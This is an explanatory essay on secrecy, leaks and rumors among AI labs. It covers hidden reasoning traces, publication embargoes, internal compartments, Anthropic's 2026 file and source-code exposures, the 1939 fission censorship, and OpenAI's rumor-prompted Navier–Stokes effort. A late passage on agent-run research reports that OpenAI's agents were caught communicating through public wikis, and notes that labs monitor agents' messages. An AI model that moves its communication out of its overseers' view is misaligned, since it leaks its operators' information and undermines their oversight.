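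In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which shows its whole chain of thought. OpenAI then began to show a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* attributes the change to pressure from R1. The reviewer had found o1 slightly better than R1 at handling messy data from the web, but preferred R1 for real applications because its mistakes were easier to diagnose. When R1 failed, the reviewer could see from its reasoning that the software that fetched the data was at fault, whereas o1 gave a wrong answer and only a vague outline of its reasoning. OpenAI also had less to protect by then, because rivals could train on R1's long chains of thought instead.

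### Delaying and blocking papers

Google DeepMind built much of its reputation on published research, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made publishing harder. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the reported rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

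DeepMind blocked other papers completely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, including papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. In some cases it also stopped papers about weaknesses in other companies' models, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind's reply did not contradict anything the scientists described. The company said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

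Six months is a long time in the reasoning race, where seven rivals released their first reasoning models within 165 days of o1-preview. If Google had held back the August 2024 study by Snell and colleagues for six months, other labs would not have read it until February 2025, after R1 came out. While it lasts, an embargo hides both that a result exists and how it was achieved, but only if the lab doesn't release a product based on the work.

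The rules may also have driven away people who knew the methods. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer," and ITdaily reports that some left directly because of this. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, estimates that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the most recent 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A six-month embargo on a paper protects much less if one of its authors joins a competitor before it ends.

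It is unclear how many of these departures the publication rules caused. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the rules, but Zeki measured the decline from 2023, two years before the Financial Times report. Current and former staff who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

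### Keeping staff apart

OpenAI also limited what its own employees could learn. In July 2025 the Financial Times described a system called "tenting," in which employees could see information only about projects they were cleared for. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says the system separated code, data and even conversations between teams. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that while OpenAI was developing o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office areas. According to Gizmodo's summary, a former engineer named French-Owen described similar divisions in the company's internal chat, with separate Slack workspaces and layers of permissions.

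The system slowed work down. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The company later began giving people access to the specific things they needed.

Compartments reduce leaks mainly because fewer people have something to leak. As a made-up example, suppose each person who knows about a result has a 0.5% chance of telling an outsider in a given year. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If 30 people know, it is about 14%.

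A lab can keep the details of a training method within a group of 30 people more easily than it can contain the news that the method works. To expand its reasoning research, OpenAI had to take computing power from other projects, and the people who lost it could tell that something else was succeeding. Managers also need to show results to win support for a project, and an internal demonstration of Q* reportedly circulated for weeks before the press heard of it.

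McKay dates the start of OpenAI's tighter security to the summer of 2024. That was too late to protect the news of Q*, and Reuters reported on Strawberry that July. Neither Reuters story mentioned reinforcement learning, so the compartments may have helped to keep the training method secret until the launch. But the first story came out before the changes, so there may be another explanation, such as sources who had seen the model but did not know how it worked.

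OpenAI sped up these measures after it accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models, but some of the measures don't address that problem. The company introduced fingerprint scanners and moved sensitive technology to offline computers, which makes its code and model parameters harder to steal. A rival can still train on a model's answers if it has access to the product.

Even in a lab that compartmentalizes information, one well-placed employee can know a lot. Buck, who estimated that an insider's knowledge gives about 2.5 months of foresight, guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider like Buck doesn't.

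### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic went further in 2022 by keeping a whole model off the market. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it tries to be thoughtful about "demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)."

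Anthropic was treating its own product as a signal. A rival that used Claude in the summer of 2022 would have learned what a chatbot could do, even if Anthropic had published nothing about how it worked. By March 2023, when the company explained its decision, ChatGPT had been public for more than three months, so rivals would have learned much less from Claude.

Holding back a model is the only one of these measures aimed directly at existence information, but it did not fully work. Rumors of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot reached OpenAI's leaders and, according to The Atlantic, prompted them to release ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint may still have delayed other companies that hadn't heard the rumors. But Anthropic described its restraint after the fact and had an interest in looking careful.

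| Measure | Protection of existence information | Protection of method information | Main cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the chain of thought | None, because customers can use the model | Partial: rivals can still train on answers and summaries | Customers find errors harder to diagnose |
| Delaying or blocking papers | Good until a product or rumor appears | Good until the authors leave or another lab publishes | Researchers lose recognition and may quit |
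| Internal compartments | Weak for large projects | Fairly good | Teams work together more slowly |
| Not releasing a model | Good against the public, weaker against rivals with friends at the lab | Good | Lost sales and a lost chance to be first |

### The Claude Mythos drafts

On March 26, 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve unpublished files from the system behind its website. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, explains that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private, and that anyone who sent the right request could get files without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge researcher, counted close to 3,000 files connected with the company's blog that had never appeared on its news or research pages.

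Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, describes one of them, a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic said it had finished training the model and called it by far the most powerful it had developed. The model belonged to a new tier named Capybara, above the company's Opus models, and got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It was expensive to run, and Anthropic planned to give it first to organizations that could use it to strengthen their defenses against hackers.

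Anthropic closed public access that same day. Nolan does not say when the exposure began, so the files could have been public for hours or months. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration," meaning the settings of its website software. It said the files were early drafts and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data.

Rivals learned from the draft that the model existed and was larger than Opus, which suggested that building bigger models still improved results for Anthropic. This was useful to any lab that still believed the 2024 reports that pre-training was reaching a limit. The draft revealed very little about how Anthropic had trained the model, and the improvement could have come from any stage of training.

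A rival had good reason to believe that the document was real, but less reason to trust every claim in it, because it was promotional text that Anthropic had written for the public. Within a day, the company turned the leak into a preannouncement by confirming the main point, telling Fortune that the model was "a step change" and the most capable it had built. Altman, by contrast, had refused to discuss the "unfortunate leak" about Q*.

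The exposure probably gave competitors only a few weeks' advance notice. Customers with early access were already testing Mythos, and Buck writes that Anthropic published evaluation results about a month after it began using the model internally. The leak was probably accidental. The same files included details of a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave. Anthropic was also about to warn the world about cybersecurity, so it was unlikely to advertise its new model through a security lapse.

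### The Claude Code source

Four days later, Anthropic made a second mistake that revealed much more about its methods. Its coding tool, Claude Code, consists of a Claude model and a "harness," software that tells the model how to use other programs and limits what it can do. Companies usually scramble such code before distributing it. *Inside Claude Code* explains that version 2.1.88, which Anthropic published on March 30, included a source map, a file that lets a reader turn the scrambled code back into the original.

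The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on March 31 and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). It gave access to more than 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version after about a day, but people had copied the code to other repositories within hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 copies.

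Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026).

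She judged the second exposure potentially more damaging than the first because a competitor could work out how the harness operates and improve its own products. The release did not contain Claude's parameters, though, so a rival could learn how Anthropic gets work out of a finished model but not how it trains one. A copy of the code also becomes less useful as Anthropic changes the product. The code contained further evidence that the Capybara model existed, as well as traces of possible future features called Kairos and autoDream.

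Engineers quickly studied the code and described its design in public, so a rival could have learned from their summaries without opening the files. It is much harder to establish whether any rival changed its research as a result. Nolan names no such company in her reports, but she wrote them on the days of the exposures, before a change could have become visible. A competitor that copied parts of the harness would have legal reasons not to say so. Similar products would not prove copying, because several companies were already building coding tools.

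The same problem applies to Mythos. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, the month before the leak. Anthropic itself predicted a wave of models with similar abilities in its draft. Any competitor that released a strong cybersecurity model later that year had probably started work on it without help from the leak.

### Physicists who tried to hide fission

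Atomic physicists faced a similar problem in early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use this process, called fission, to build a bomb. The historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard and his friends tried to stop papers on fission from circulating freely. Under their plan, authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

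Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when he first heard the idea of secrecy, but he later agreed to delay his own papers. British and American physicists offered support, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. They feared that a competitor would publish first and leave them struggling to raise money for nuclear power research. They also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Google DeepMind's embargo has the same weakness today, since it does not stop DeepSeek or a university from publishing a similar method.

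Szilard also gave away information by asking for secrecy. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot that fission might release neutrons, that this could make bombs possible, and that Fermi was doing experiments to find out. Two days later Fermi wrote that he was working on fission, but he didn't mention secrecy. Joliot's team therefore knew it had competition, and in March it published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

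Physicists took more than a year after that spring to achieve fairly complete censorship. By then anyone could read that each fission released two or three neutrons and which form of uranium was responsible. Later discoveries stayed secret, including that carbon could slow neutrons well enough to run a reactor and that reactors could produce plutonium for a bomb. The censorship protected information about methods, but it came too late to hide that a bomb might be possible.

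### What Flerov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov co-discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he searched foreign journals for new work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found nothing from England, the United States or Germany in the previous two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own program.

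The missing papers were strong evidence because Flerov knew how much physicists had been publishing before. Fermi had assumed in 1939 that every nuclear physics laboratory was trying to understand fission. Journals were still appearing in 1942, so a general collapse of scientific publishing could not explain the gap. War work on other subjects could have drawn some physicists away, but that was a less convincing reason for a whole field in three countries to stop publishing.

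Flerov could not tell from the silence how to build a bomb or who was closest to one. The American program became far larger than the German one, yet both looked the same in the journals. The Soviet government also did not rely on his reasoning alone. It recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. His letter may have prompted officials to take the subject more seriously, but the spies provided better evidence.

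### Looking for gaps in AI research

A rival could have looked for a similar gap in OpenAI's publications. *Let's Verify Step by Step* named reinforcement learning as the next step in May 2023, and Noam Brown posted his job notice for reasoning research that September. When OpenAI announced o1 a year later, it had still published no detailed account of the reinforcement learning step. A rival who noticed this might have suspected that the work was going well.

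But the paper could also have been missing because the work had failed, since labs seldom announce their dead ends. The job notice was evidence against failure, because a lab is less likely to add people to a project it's about to drop. Without some evidence of continued investment, a missing paper is only weak evidence of success.

Labs now publish less in general, which makes this kind of inference even weaker. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has a secret breakthrough on some subject, and that a lab with one would stay silent 95% of the time. If labs normally publish so much that a lab without a breakthrough would be silent only 5% of the time, silence raises the rival's estimate to about 68%. If labs hold back most of their work anyway, and one without a breakthrough would be silent 80% of the time, silence raises the estimate only to about 12%.

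Anthropic has said since 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research, so rivals can infer almost nothing from the absence of such a paper. When Google DeepMind publishes nothing on a subject, its reported rules mean it could be withholding a valuable technique, a weakness in Gemini or a flaw in a competitor's model. DeepSeek has published its methods and even some of its failures, so its sudden silence on one subject would be more informative.

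A fixed delay leaves only a temporary gap in publications. If a lab starts holding every paper on a subject for six months, outsiders see few new papers on it during those months. After that, papers appear at the old rate, each six months out of date. A careful reader could notice the drop and infer that the lab considers the subject sensitive. The lab can avoid revealing this by delaying papers on every subject, but then it frustrates many more of its researchers to protect a few secrets.

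Rivals can also watch for researchers who stop publishing, but that evidence is easy to misread. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors. According to Nolan, 13 have left the company, and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the preceding year. Some moved to Gemini, and others to fields such as enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. A rival who noticed only that many of them had stopped publishing on proteins at DeepMind might mistake these moves for a secret project.

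## What changes when AI does the research

A lab that hears a rumor about a problem can now assign thousands of copies of a model to it without waiting for a research team to become free. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it before the original researchers have got the most out of their idea. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions in response. Willison (2026) quoted the warning on September 9. Tao named no company in the passage, but he almost certainly meant OpenAI, which had announced a solution to a famous problem the day before and said that a rumor had helped to prompt the work.

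### The Navier–Stokes rumor

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, named by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up," meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The institute offers $1 million for a solution. A solver can either prove that blowup never happens or give an example of it, and the official rules allow the example to include a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow.

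Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on such problems in a personal capacity for nearly a year, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to August 15. They had shown that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, a major result but not one of the prize problems. According to Scientific American, the proof had passed a computer check, but the models' explanation of it was barely readable, so the pair began rewriting it.

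OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

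OpenAI also tried some easier problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents, copies of the model that work on their own with software tools, solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. On September 5, about 88 hours after the effort began, about 10,000 agents working as a group found a blowup with an outside force. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already on sale, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

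When OpenAI contacted the pair on September 6, it still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes, and only then learned that they had solved a version of Euler. So the rumor was wrong about the problem, and it was misleading about who had done the work because it credited Anthropic with a private collaboration. Buckmaster said he heard the rumor from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain. Both teams published on September 8.

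### Did the rumor cause the effort?

OpenAI says it was "inspired by these rumors" and by the sudden improvement in its model. This is good evidence that the rumor was a cause, because the admission made the company look as if it had raced to beat two academics. The model was also a cause, since a lab with such a model would surely have tried it on famous problems eventually, but without the rumor it would probably not have started that day. This is therefore a case of redirection, better documented than any in the history of o1, though a narrow one. OpenAI moved computing power for a few days to solve a mathematics problem, and nothing suggests that it changed how it builds its models.

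Other claims about the episode remain allegations. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and that it concentrated on outside forces after hearing about the pair's work. If he is right, OpenAI heard about the method as well as the news that something had worked. OpenAI says it had given the versions with and without a blowup to separate groups of agents. The official statement of the problem mentions the outside force, so the agents could have tried one without a leak. A dated record of the prompts could settle much of this, and OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts.

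Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who spoke to Buckmaster, also says he was surprised to learn on their call that the pair had solved Euler, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. TNW said it could not verify either man's account of their private conversations.

The pair had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product, which raises the possibility of a much more direct leak. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats this as a test of whether scientists can safely use a lab's tools on unpublished discoveries. The question also matters to rival labs, because Alpöge was an Anthropic employee entering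 his ideas into a competitor's software.

A more accurate rumor would have been more useful to OpenAI, which had to try all the prize problems. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post on his blog What's new, Tao wrote that mathematicians now widely expected a Navier–Stokes blowup to be possible, first with an outside force and then without one, partly because of the pair's results. A specialist who knew what the pair had really proved could have guessed which prize problem to attack.

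### What people have verified

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the result as a solution, but the Clay Institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The institute therefore could not award a prize before the autumn of 2028, and OpenAI says it will not claim one.

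Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the real problem.

On October 6, OpenAI followed the September proof with 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, published in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

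Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI brought in five outside physicists to check that the Lean code matched the problem. They were satisfied that it did, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose version.

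On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup without outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says two Lean organizations certified it a day later.

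| Result | Who announced it | Date in 2026 | Checks by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | OpenAI | September 8 | OpenAI's own Lean check; no Clay Institute decision |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | October 6 | Lean proofs for many; the rest may contain errors |
| First part of the Yang–Mills problem | OpenAI | October 26 | Accepted by five physicists whom OpenAI chose; prose proof unpublished |
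| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | November 20 | No reported check outside the team; a numerical certificate it needs is unreleased |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | November 20 | Certified by Lean specialists; no human-readable proof |

Signals passed in both directions during these months. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He had worked in the area since long before then, so OpenAI's work may have raised his confidence but did not give him the idea.

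### Why cheap research makes vague rumors worth acting on

At a news conference, OpenAI representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Willison got the same figure by multiplying the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems by Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would come to about $6.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

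In the earlier illustrative calculation, a search through four possible recipes at $50 million each lost $66 million on average, even after a press report. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to $10 million and nothing else changes, the same search gains about $73 million on average with the report and still loses about $9 million without it. At the lower cost, a vague rumor is enough to justify the whole search, rather than only a few small tests as before.

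OpenAI's response fits this pattern. It didn't know which two problems someone had supposedly solved, but it had the resources to try all six that remained open. Willison points to a similar change in computer security, where news that a program has an unpatched flaw may be enough for someone to set agents to find it.

People with unfinished results have less time to finish them once word gets out. Buckmaster and Alpöge published in a hurry in September. In November, hours after Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, a mathematician announced a draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo had shown the draft to colleagues months before, but that by his own account it was far from ready.

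Mathematics suits this kind of race unusually well because the problem statements are public and a computer can check the answers. A lab only needs to learn from a rumor that a solution is within reach. But a lab that hears of a rival's new training method has no problem statement to give its agents, and it can test a guess only by training a model.

### What a rumor does to a lead

Suppose a leading lab gets a new training method to work and conceals it for 10 months, until it releases a product. A rival that starts at the release needs 4 months to reproduce the method, so the follower lag is 14 months. If the rival believes a rumor at month 2 and starts then, the lag is 6 months. The 14-month lag is close to DeepSeek's actual lag with R1.

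If AI makes research five times faster at both labs, reproduction takes 0.8 months, and the rival's lag shrinks to 10.8 months without the rumor and 2.8 months with it. But the leader also gets five times as much done in each of those months, so its lead equals 54 months of progress at the old pace without the rumor and 14 months with it. The rumor still saves the rival 8 calendar months, but the leader now makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in 40.

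The calculation assumes that the leader keeps its secret for as long as before, that the rumor comes out no sooner, and that the speed-up covers everything, including training runs that depend on hardware. Its least realistic assumption is that a rival can work as well from a rumor as from a released product.

Suppose instead that the rival needs three times as long when it has only the rumor, because it has to find the recipe itself. At the old pace that takes 12 months, so a rival that starts at month 2 finishes at month 14, the same time as if it had waited for the product. With research five times faster, the search takes 2.4 months and the rival finishes at month 4.4, more than six months sooner than by waiting. Rivals may have gained little from the Q* reports because a slow search used up their head start, and a similar rumor could help them much more once AI does most of the research.

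| Case | Lag without the rumor | Lag with the rumor | Worth at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 14 months | 6 months | 14 and 6 months |
| Both labs five times faster | 10.8 months | 2.8 months | 54 and 14 months |
| Both faster, but work from a rumor takes three times as long | 10.8 months | 4.4 months | 54 and 22 months |
| Only the leader is faster | 14 months | 6 months | 70 and 30 months |
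| Both faster, and the leader conceals for only 2 months | 2.8 months | 2.8 months | 14 and 14 months |

In the last case the product comes out at the same time as the rumor, so the rumor is worthless. How long the leader stays silent matters more than how fast the follower works.

### Will leaks keep rivals close?

In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. The economist Robin Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements made in many places, which would spread through trade, copying and leaks. He pointed to farming and industry, whose benefits had spread well beyond the people who started them.

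Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether one project's improvements would help another. Yudkowsky thought AI systems with different designs would have difficulty sharing what they had learned. The record since then favors Hanson on this point. For example, reasoning models spread quickly after o1.

Yudkowsky's argument about speed is harder to answer. If research at both labs runs fifty times faster, the rival in the example can reproduce the method in about two and a half days. But it still hears nothing for the first two months, and by the time it has reproduced the method, the leader has made more than eight years of progress at the old pace. Leaks keep rivals close only if they speed up along with the research, and gossip between friends at different labs may not.

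In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom judged from past technology races that the leading project would probably be a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the change from human-level to far superhuman AI takes only days or weeks, a second project is unlikely to be going through it at the same time, but if it takes years, several probably will be. If the change takes an intermediate amount of time, either is possible.

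Buck of Redwood Research expects the information gap between insiders and outsiders to narrow at first and then perhaps widen. For now, competition forces companies to release models soon after finishing them. But a company whose AI systems were speeding up its own research might become confident enough in its lead to delay releases, he writes, and "gossip might dry up." He adds that two months of information would matter far more once AI was speeding up research. If research ran five times faster, the 2.5 months of foresight he credits to insiders would cover more than a year of progress at the old pace.

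A lab could also keep quiet more easily if AI agents did most of the work, because fewer people would know about it. It can monitor its agents' messages and erase their memories, which it can't do with employees. But agents can cause leaks too. Willison wrote in early September that people had caught OpenAI's agents communicating through public wikis. A lab that needs to raise money also has to show investors something. Buck mentions a California law that requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but those reports go to a state office, so rivals would not necessarily learn anything from them.

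In September, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof 11 days after it began training the model responsible. By late November, Anthropic had an internal version of Claude that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis. This gives Hanson's side some support, because the two labs appear to have been close. But the labs' problems were different, Alpöge chose the approach to his, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's progress depended on anything it heard about OpenAI's model.

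### What labs' reports on automated research tell rivals

Two days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

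In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much Claude had done.

Both companies chose their own definitions and did their own measuring, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A rival should therefore trust the direction of the figures more than their size. It should also be careful about using them to estimate how much faster a lab works. If a lab did all its tasks one after another, and AI cut the time for 26% of the work to zero, the lab would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To be five times as fast, it would need AI to do that for 80% of the work. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead,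 or smaller, because a task that Claude leads still takes time.

Rumors, leaks and executive hints are mainly reports that something works. A rival of Anthropic whose agents lead 5% of its research learns that a much higher share may be possible, and its managers may give the problem more people and computing power. The rival learns little about how Anthropic trained Claude to do the work or which tasks Anthropic handed over first.

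The mathematical proofs are better evidence of ability, since outsiders can check them, but they are less direct evidence about AI research. Yudkowsky argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Understanding AI said the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Computers can check the scores from many AI experiments, as they can check proofs, but producing each score may take a long and expensive training run.

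OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort gave competitors details of its method. They could read how the company divided its agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them to the others. Five days before the announcement, Tao had described a company that solves the problem out of public view and adds almost nothing to mathematics, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). OpenAI was more open than that, because it published the proof and described the search. But it did not explain how it had trained the model, which is what another lab would most want to know.
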